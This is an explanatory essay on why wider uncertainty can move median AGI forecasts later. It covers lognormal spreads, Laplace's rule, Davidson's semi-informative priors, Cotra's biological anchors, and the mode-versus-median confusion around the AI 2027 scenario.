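# How wide uncertainty moves median AGI forecasts later

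## What a median AGI date says and leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. The public usually sees a forecast of its arrival as a single year. That year summarizes a probability distribution, in which the forecaster divides 100% among the years when AGI might arrive and perhaps "never". The published year is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived.

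Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within two years, but one has a median just under four years away and the other just over seven. Their medians could differ because they disagree about how fast AI is improving, or because the second forecaster is less sure of the date and spreads the remaining 90% over a much longer period.

Published forecasts differ by far more than that. Generalist forecasters, who have a record of accuracy on questions across many subjects, tend to give later dates than insiders, who work or recently worked at a company building frontier AI. The gap could come from differences in how uncertain the two groups are, from different expectations about progress, or from both. Separating these requires knowing when a wider distribution has a later median, because widening a distribution can also leave the median unchanged or move it earlier.

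### Reading a forecast as a curve

A forecast is easiest to picture as a cumulative curve, whose height at any future date is the chance that AGI will have arrived by then. A percentile is the date when the curve reaches a given probability. For example, there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives by the 10th percentile and a 50% chance that it arrives by the median, which is the 50th percentile. The 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, leaving a 10% chance on either side. The mode is the most likely arrival date, where the curve climbs most steeply.

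Here are the two forecasters again, with invented numbers, in years from the day of the forecast:

| | Narrow forecaster | Wide forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 10th percentile | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Median | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 90th percentile | 7.2 | 26 |
| Chance of arrival within five years | 71% | 36% |

The two forecasters nearly agree about the mode, which is slightly earlier for the wide forecaster, but their forecasts diverge after that. At 7.2 years, the narrow forecaster is 90% sure that AGI will have arrived, while the wide forecaster puts the probability at 50%. The medians alone don't show that the two agree about the first two years, or how far the wide forecast extends. If the last 10% of its probability moved from decades to centuries away, its median would still be 7.2 years.

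*Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord at Forethought, examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast is for AI that matches the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. By US presidential term, 28% of the probability falls in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord objects to summarizing this as "four years" because nearly everyone would take that to mean "three to five". Ord also suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, someone who says the world could change within a few years and someone who says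 ten or twenty years is more likely could both be correctly describing the same wide distribution.

An AGI date given in conversation may not be a median. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note on this ambiguity, starts with the mean. If there is any chance, however small, that AGI never arrives, the mean waiting time is infinite or undefined. A forecaster can still use a mean by averaging only over the futures in which AGI does arrive. The median doesn't need this restriction as long as "never" has a probability below half. The note suggests that most people probably have the median in mind, though a commenter under it usually thinks of the mode, which tends to give earlier dates.

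Even a properly stated median depends on how the question was asked. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw answers from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Half of the respondents gave dates for set probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for set dates. One question asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Among respondents who gave dates, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median answer was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Both versions ask for points on the same curve, so the question format alone can change the median by a factor of two. Adamczewski advises against publishing only the median and prefers to give two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates.

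### Why the late side is longer

In the table, the wide forecaster's 90th percentile is almost 19 years after the median, while the 10th percentile is only about five years before it. A distribution with a longer tail towards late dates is right-skewed. AGI forecasts tend to have this shape because AGI can't arrive in the past, but there is no limit to how late it could arrive. With a median of seven years, half the probability has to fit into the next seven years, while the rest can be spread over any later dates. A missing idea or a long shortage of computing power may add decades to the wait, but good luck can shorten it by at most seven years.

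An AGI forecast skews toward later dates when its uncertainty is about as large as the expected wait, because the present limits how early AGI can arrive. Most people who forecast AGI are this uncertain. Someone who was sure of 2045 to within a couple of years could hold a symmetric distribution, since today would be too far away to limit it.

Ord compares three 2023 forecasts of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, by Kokotajlo and two other AI forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves had the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts. Adamczewski found a related asymmetry when averaging survey answers about how many years it would take to reach a 90% chance of machines outdoing workers at every task. The median answer was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000. This skew is across respondents rather than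 within one person's forecast, but it arises in a similar way, since no answer can fall below zero and a few respondents entered enormous numbers.

### Measuring width as a ratio

The lognormal distribution is the usual simple model for a waiting time with this shape. The logarithm of the waiting time then follows a symmetric bell curve. This makes the forecaster's uncertainty symmetric in ratios, so a forecaster who uses it considers AGI exactly as likely to take less than half the median time as more than double. Both invented forecasters have lognormal distributions.

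The width of a lognormal is its log spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the waiting time. Since a difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio between the original numbers, σ measures width as a ratio, not in years. At σ = 1, the median waiting time is 3.6 times the 10th percentile, and the 90th percentile is 3.6 times the median. The ratio is 3.6 because the 10th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, and e to the power 1.28 is 3.6. At σ = 0.5, the ratio is only 1.9. This accounts for the whole difference between the two forecasters, because a 10th percentile of two years gives a median of 3.8 years when multiplied by 1.9 and 7.2 years when multiplied by 3.6.

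Which of two forecasts is wider can depend on whether width is measured in years or as a ratio. In the same Forethought essay, Ord gives a personal forecast for "transformative AI", roughly AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, about 12 years away at the time of writing, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. In years, that is much wider than Kokotajlo's interval of roughly 1 to 25. But Ord's median is four times his 10th percentile, and so is Kokotajlo's (four years against one). Both ratios correspond to a σ of about 1.1. Leaving aside that the two are forecasting somewhat different events, Ord's median is later because the early half of his distribution lies about three times as far out, and almost none of the difference comes from greater width in this sense.

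The lognormal fits the late halves of these forecasts less well. With that σ, it would put the 90th percentile at four times the median, but Kokotajlo's is more than six times the median and Ord's is more than eight. So the lognormal probably understates the length of the tail such forecasters have in mind. It fits reasonably well between an early percentile and the median, which is the part that matters here.

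### Who makes the forecasts

Superforecasters are the best-known generalists. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators gave that name to the most accurate 2% of participants in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The company Good Judgment Inc has since certified others through its own tournaments, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed there, starts from base rates and the exact terms of the question. A public remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was the biggest influence on his forecast of when AI would help solve a famous problem in mathematics, and Mayland had to decide how far to trust the remark. Generalists' forecasts can therefore already include insiders' opinions, though with less than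 full weight.

Experts here are academic and policy specialists. Their forecasts, like those of superforecasters, mostly reach the public through panels that ask for percentiles. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one with more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates the panel gave for AGI in April and May 2026 at the 25%, 50% and 75% levels. The expert median was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving this century. The panel's expert group also includes AI industry insiders. Some forecasters instead publish a model, which calculates a distribution over dates from uncertain inputs, such as the computing power AGI will need.

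Insiders mostly speak in interviews and essays, where they seldom give a distribution. Kokotajlo is an exception. Hassabis is more typical. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026), with no probability attached to the range. If the range is an 80% interval, σ is about 0.16, which would be extraordinary confidence. If it only marks the most likely time, it barely constrains the median. The wide forecaster in the table has a mode of 2.7 years, inside Hassabis's range, but a median of 7.2 years.

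Insiders sometimes indicate how wide their distributions are. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), Hassabis said in June 2026 that AGI was three to five years away, with an error of no more than a year. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. "Almost certainly" implies a high but unspecified percentile, which suggests a short late tail. Both remarks suggest that these insiders hold narrow distributions, but neither is precise enough to estimate σ without guesswork.

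Tables can include guessed percentiles without readers noticing. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, summarises company leaders as expecting AGI in two to five years. Its comparison of groups then lists their forecast, as of January 2025, as a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. That percentile can't be derived from the range alone.

None of these groups is obviously more credible than the others. Company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems, and 80,000 Hours judges that they have been among the most right about recent progress, though too optimistic. But they also need to raise money, and people who doubted that AGI was near were less likely to end up in their jobs. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting near-term political and economic events, and that skill may not carry over to something without precedent. AI researchers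 know the technology, but those surveyed in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

### What counts as arrival

Sources define AGI differently, which limits any comparison of their dates. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote to the same results describes the threshold as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, includes robotic abilities in its definition. OpenAI announced in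 September 2026 that its newest model marked the start of the "AGI era", as International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can sensibly plan for the cloud from the valley, but once the mist begins to thicken they will not agree on when they entered it. A few years of disagreement about when AGI's threshold was crossed hardly matters if a forecaster's median is decades away, but it could be longer than the whole wait if the median is two to three years away.

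Small changes in a question's wording can move the median by decades. The 2023 survey of researchers included separate questions about machines that outdo people at every task and machines that could take over every occupation. Using the same method as earlier analysts, Adamczewski found a median of 2047 for the tasks and 2110 for the occupations, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks.

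## What widening does to a median depends on what is held fixed

The narrow and wide forecasters in the opening example share a 10th percentile of two years, so the wide forecaster has the later median. If they shared a mean instead, the wide forecaster would have the earlier median. Whose median is later therefore depends on which part of the forecast they agree about, as well as on who is less certain.

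### Agreeing on the chance of arrival by one date

For a lognormal, a short derivation gives the size of the effect. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve centred on ln(median), with standard deviation σ. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the centre, that has a probability p below it. It is −1.28 for 10%, 0 for 50% and +0.52 for 70%. A forecaster who gives a probability p of arrival by time t has placed ln(t) exactly z(p) standard deviations from the centre, so ln(t) = ln(median) + σ × z(p). Rearranged, this becomes:

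ln(median) = ln(t) − σ × z(p)

A larger σ makes the median later if p is below 50%, because z(p) is then negative, and earlier if p is above 50%. If p is exactly 50%, t is the median, so widening doesn't move it.

This table shows the median wait in years for three widths, depending on what the forecaster refuses to change:

| What stays the same | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance within 2 years | 3.8 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
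| 70% chance within 10 years | 7.7 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Mean wait of 10 years | 8.8 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Mode of 3 years | 3.9 | 8.2 | 28.5 |

The top row fixes 10% of the probability by year two, which leaves 90% after it. A wider distribution puts more of that 90% in the distant future, so the cumulative curve takes longer to climb from 10% to 50%. The row below fixes 70% by year ten. Widening spreads that 70% closer to the present, so the curve reaches 50% sooner. The same holds for any two cumulative curves that cross once, lognormal or not. The wider one is higher before the crossing and lower after it, so its median is later if they cross below 50% and earlier if they cross above 50%.

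The second row is more realistic than it looks. Someone who remained as nearly certain as Dario Amodei that AGI will arrive by 2030, but became less sure of everything else, would have to move their median earlier because they could put almost no probability after 2030.

Widening also moves the median more when forecasters agree on an earlier point in the distribution. If two forecasters agree on the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, raising σ by 0.5 multiplies the median by 1.9. The factor is 3.2 if they agree only on the 1% date, and 1.1 if they agree on the 40% date. So two people who agree that AGI is very unlikely this year can still have very different medians.

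*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which supplied the dates for *AI 2027*, contains a small example. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Nikola Jurkovic each estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One input was the time needed to make a capable AI coder fast and cheap enough. Both put the 10th percentile at one month, but Lifland put the 90th at 48 months and Jurkovic at 36. They treated the input as lognormal, which makes the median the geometric mean of the two percentiles (the square root of their product), so Lifland's median was 6.9 months and Jurkovic's was 6.0. Because their 10th percentiles were the same, Lifland's extra allowance for slow outcomes made his median almost a month longer.

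For another input, the time needed to handle large codebases, Lifland started from a median of three months, then divided and multiplied it by six to get a range from half a month to 18 months. Using a factor of ten would have made the range much wider without changing the median.

### Keeping the median, or the mean

Whole forecasts can widen like this too. In December 2025 the group behind *AI 2027* published a new model of AI progress (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo each ran it with their own inputs, then adjusted the results because they didn't fully trust it. Kokotajlo kept the median and moved probability outwards in both directions, ending with a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

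Lifland instead moved the median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The main reasons were unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland expected both to make the true date later than the model's, and an earlier version of the model had given dates that were too early. Both forecasters distrusted the model, but only Lifland had a view about which way it was likely to be wrong. Distrust alone is a reason to widen a distribution, but moving its median later requires a reason to expect delay or to keep some early percentile fixed.

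Their colleague Brendan Halstead made a similar adjustment in August 2026, in the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The model gave a 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. A lognormal fitted to the original pair has a σ of about 1.2 and a median 1.8 years away, while one fitted to the revised pair has a σ of about 1.5 and a median 2.3 years away. The two curves cross at a probability of around 25%, so Halstead in effect widened the forecast around an early percentile, and the median moved later, as the rule requires. Two points are not much to fit a curve to, but they show why correcting overconfidence can move a forecast later when the stated probabilities are already well above 50%.

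Widening a lognormal forecast while holding its mean fixed moves the median earlier. The mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), because a few very long waits pull the average up. For the mean to stay at ten years as the late tail grows, most other outcomes must come sooner. At σ = 1.5, the median is only 3.2 years. This case matters less for AGI than for building costs, since few people forecast AGI by its mean. Still, someone who expects AGI in "about ten years on average, but with enormous uncertainty" may not realize that this implies a median well below ten years.

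### Not knowing the yearly chance

Some forecasts start from a yearly chance of success instead of an explicit spread of dates. If that chance is known and the same every year, it determines the distribution of waiting times, including the median. Uncertainty about the chance widens the distribution, and the effect on the median again depends on what the forecaster holds fixed.

The classic treatment is Laplace's rule of succession. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. To apply the rule to AGI, a forecaster starts by treating every yearly probability of success between 0 and 100% as equally plausible, then updates after each year of failure. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of no success in the next m years is (n + 1)/(n + m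 + 1).

People usually date AI research from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without AGI on most definitions. The rule gives a 1.4% chance of AGI in the next year and 12.3% in the next ten (1 − 71/81). The median is 71 years away, when the probability of still having no AGI falls to 71/142, or one half. In general, the median wait is one year longer than the time already spent.

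Now compare a forecaster who is sure that the yearly chance is constant and has chosen it to give the same 12.3% over ten years. This forecaster's median is only about 53 years. The forecasts agree on the first decade and then separate:

| | Uncertain rate (Laplace) | Known rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Median wait | 71 years | 53 years |
| Chance of no AGI after 100 years | 42% | 27% |
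| 90th percentile | 639 years | 175 years |

The separation arises because only the forecaster who is uncertain about the rate learns from further failures. If AGI is easy, it probably arrives early, so a long run of further failures would be evidence that it is hard. That forecaster would therefore lower the yearly chance as the failures mount, to 1.2% after ten more years and 0.7% after 71 more. The forecaster who is sure of the rate would keep the yearly chance at 1.3%.

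This follows the same pattern as the lognormal. Averaging over several possible rates always gives a curve that starts above the known-rate curve and crosses below it once. If the two forecasters had agreed on a date by which AGI was 70% likely, the one uncertain about the rate would have had the earlier median.

Widening moves the median later by a modest factor of 1.35 here, and under Laplace's rule the factor cannot exceed 1.44, however small the first-decade chance that the two distributions share. Most of the 71-year median comes from the low chance in the first decade. The 90th percentile moves later by a factor of nearly four.

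### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to forecast AGI this way. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had spent the years since 1956 in isolation, hearing only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. With 64 years of failure up to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

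Davidson thought this was much too high. Before any evidence, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten years. Nobody should have believed those odds for AGI in 1956, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The result also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last, which is an arbitrary choice. The chance of success in the first decade falls to 83% if each attempt lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

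The repair is to replace Laplace's assumptions with four inputs that the forecaster has to choose:

- the probability of success on the first attempt, which reflects how hard the problem looked at the outset
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast the forecaster loses hope as failures accumulate (fewer means faster)
- the date when serious effort began
- what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work, or a given percentage increase in the computing power used to develop AI

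If the first-attempt probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next attempt after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Davidson estimated N by looking at other classes of event. One class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. Davidson listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Another class was technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson considered all these comparisons weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 per calendar year, with 1/300 as the central value.

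With one virtual success and a 1956 start, 1/300 gives a 4.2% chance by 2036 and a median 363 years after 2020. Switching to half a virtual success, which is also within the range Davidson found reasonable, lowers the chance by 2036 to about 3.6% but moves the median to roughly 640 years after 2020. A near-term probability therefore does little to determine the median. Davidson concluded that the number of virtual successes hardly matters, which is true of the chance by 2036, the quantity the work set out to estimate, but not of the median.

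Research staff and computing power were both growing quickly, so counting attempts by either one instead of by calendar year fits many more attempts into the period to 2036. The central estimate for 2036 rises to 8% if attempts are researcher-years and 15% if they are increases in computing power. Davidson combined the three approaches, giving each an initial weight of 30% and reserving 10% for AGI being impossible, then updated the weights on the failure to build AGI so far. This gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Less favourable inputs gave 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100. The most favourable inputs gave 18% and 35%, which still puts the median after 2100.

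Around the same time, Open Philanthropy had another forecast, known as biological anchors, which estimated the computing power needed to train transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and other biological quantities. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about a 2022 forecasting tournament, quotes one team's notes that set the two side by side. The notes rely on a summary by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy:

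| | By 2036 | Mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | 80% |

The forecasts nearly agree about 2036. By the middle of the century they are almost 40 percentage points apart. Measured from 2020, a lognormal with a 10% chance by 2036 and a median in 2055 has a σ of about 0.6. One that passes through Davidson's 8% and 20% has a σ of about 2.9, and it predicts 14% by 2060, close to the stated 13%. Its median is almost 900 years away. Nobody should take that date seriously, since it extends the curve far beyond anything Davidson estimated, but it does allow a test. If the semi-informative forecast kept its 8% by 2036 and took on the narrower σ of biological anchors, its median would be about 2058. Nearly all of the difference between the medians therefore comes from spread, and almost none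 from the chance in the first 16 years. (The events differ somewhat, since transformative AI means AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's.)

The distribution is wider because Davidson deliberately left out some evidence. The framework takes no account of how capable current systems are or how fast they are improving. It also sets no date or amount of computing power by which AGI will probably have arrived. Biological anchors does, because it assumes that some affordable amount of computing power would probably be enough. Without such a limit, each failure to reach AGI can only move the remaining probability later. Davidson listed these omissions as weaknesses and presented the result as a starting point for updating on other evidence. By the end of 2026 there was a great deal of other evidence, so the 2021 percentages are more useful as an illustration of width than as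 a forecast.

### When one forecaster gives a mode and another a median

Forecasters often name the year they think most likely, which is the mode of their distribution. For a lognormal, median = mode × exp(σ²), so if the mode is held fixed, the median moves later very quickly as σ grows. In the last row of the first table, the mode is three years, and the median is 3.9 years at σ = 0.5 and 28.5 years at σ = 1.5.

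Two forecasts that share a mode agree less than two that share an early percentile. The chance of arrival by the mode is 31% at σ = 0.5, 16% at σ = 1 and 7% at σ = 1.5. Two people who both think AGI is most likely to arrive in the third year from now may therefore differ by a factor of four on the chance that it arrives by then.

Comparing one person's mode with another's median can suggest a disagreement where there is none. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for AI that matches top human experts peaks in 2028 but has a median of December 2030. An article could quote either year accurately, so two accurate articles could make Kokotajlo appear to disagree with himself. Lifland's median for the same milestone was January 2035, which is about seven years after Kokotajlo's mode but four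 years after his median.

Lifland published modes and medians together in May 2025, after correcting the models behind *Timelines Forecast*. Each row comes from thousands of simulated paths to a superhuman coder:

| Model | Modal year | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizon, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
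| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2027 and 2028 about equal | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

The median is later than the mode in every row, typically by about two years. The corrections also shifted each forecast unevenly. In the time-horizon model, they moved the mode one year later, the median 18 months later and the 90th percentile 13 years later.

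The gap is only two years because these medians were so close to the forecast date. At σ = 1 the mode falls at 37% of the median wait, however long that wait is, so it comes 6.3 years before a median ten years away and almost 16 years before a median 25 years away. Comparing insiders' most likely years with generalists' medians therefore exaggerates the gap between the groups, especially when the generalists' medians are late.

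### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

This confusion has surrounded the best-known AGI scenario since its publication. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began drafting it in January 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by February 2025, two months before publication.

*AI 2027* kept its date. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for general readers, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and that changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had roughly a one-in-five chance of going at least that fast. That is compatible with 2027 being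 the mode, since a lognormal with a σ of 0.84 has a 20% chance of arrival by its mode.

Critics objected that most people read a year in a title as a prediction. If 2027 passed without AGI, they argued, the public would dismiss the authors and perhaps everyone else who had warned about AI. Some readers also found the title misleading because the authors themselves thought AGI would probably arrive later.

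The AI 2027 team replied that it had disclosed the difference. In the scenario's first footnote, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the team had written that its median was "somewhat longer" and that the story depicted "something like our mode". In November 2025 it moved the point into the foreword and added that it didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive. Setting a story in the most likely year is also defensible, because a scenario has to happen at some particular time and the median of a skewed distribution may be a rather unlikely year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland was less strict about which statistic the story used. He said that the team had tried to depict what it thought most likely and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

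A story's date can also differ from the mode because of how the story is written. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next. If a writer gives each stage its most likely length, the total tends to be shorter than the most likely total, because each stage is more likely to run far over that length than equally far under it. The simulations in *Timelines Forecast* independently found 2027 to be among the most likely years, so this doesn't undermine that choice. But it is a reason to take a modal date from a distribution instead of adding up the stages of a plausible story.

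The footnote didn't prevent the confusion. In the winter of 2025–26, newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their predictions. According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old modal year with a date produced by setting every input in the new model to its median. This third kind of summary can differ considerably from the median of all the simulated dates. The displayed inputs were also Lifland's, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The project wrote to the publications. According to a reply under the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, only one answered, and it denied any error.

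The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as the project assumes in its records, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years. Measuring from the 2027 mode to the new median gives three and a half years, which overstates the delay by a year. The project conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

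The delay didn't last, and by April 2026 both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecasts much earlier still, mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly due to AI itself. All the authors now expected an AI that could replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They gave between a 35% and a 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. For those at the upper end of that range, the median as well as the mode now fell before 2028.

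## From uncertain compute requirements to uncertain dates

Some forecasters spread probability over how much computing power AGI will take, rather than directly over dates, and then estimate when someone will be able to afford that much. The best-known example is biological anchors, the forecast that gave a much higher chance of arrival by mid-century than Davidson's. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, allowed for requirements that differed by more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but this extreme uncertainty did very little to delay the median.

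### Estimating the requirement

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how many floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using the human brain as the reference point because it is the only known example of general intelligence.

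Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumed that an AI model would need ten times as many, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training it is then:

training operations = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

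A "subjective second" is the time the model takes to process what a person processes in a second. The number of examples grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. The middle term, the "effective horizon length", is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. It may be about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months or years for learning a complex new skill. Cotra found the whole range plausible and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

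She therefore divided the range into three hypotheses and added three others that draw on biology in different ways:

| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
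| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | Not estimated | 10% |

The evolution figure comes from multiplying about 10²¹ creatures alive at a time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's, by 10⁴ operations per second per creature and 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution. Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She thought the long-horizon hypothesis was a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that the compute it implies, or less, would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because human feedback, and skills that carry over from short tasks to long ones, might make very long training examples unnecessary.

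Each hypothesis has its own wide probability curve, and Cotra combined the curves by taking their weighted average. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the estimates run from 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime hypothesis to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution hypothesis. The middle of the combined curve is around 10³⁵, about 12 orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of the time.

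### Turning computation into dates

Three more forecasts give the computation that a developer can afford in each year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* summarises them:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall.
- Spending on the largest training run grows quickly to 2025, then doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
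- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years or so, up to a limit that depends on the hypothesis.

For each year, the model adds up the probabilities of all the compute requirements that are affordable by then. Cotra assumed that if none of the hypotheses was right, transformative AI would not arrive this century. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her conservative inputs gave a median of 2090 and her aggressive inputs gave 2040.

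These are the dates when the computation becomes affordable, which may not be quite when AGI arrives. Cotra expected the model to overestimate the probability for the next few years, when data, testing or regulation could still delay AI. She also expected it to underestimate the probability for the 2070s, because researchers would probably have found another way to build it by then.

In 2022, Cotra moved the forecast's median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. She now required less of AI to count it as transformative and was more confident that scaling up existing methods would produce it. She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were using chips more efficiently. By 2026 Cotra was at METR,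 and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that software predictions she had made that January already looked much too conservative.

The largest error was in the rate of progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander reports John Crox's comparison of the original inputs with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra had expected effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and prices were fairly close, but she had expected algorithms to make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they made it about three times as efficient. She had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers and said she had spent less time on it than on any other part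 of the model.

Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes roughly 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold, so the faster rate would move the date from around 2042 to around 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because her model assumes that growth slows. Crox put the new rates into Davidson's 2023 successor model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

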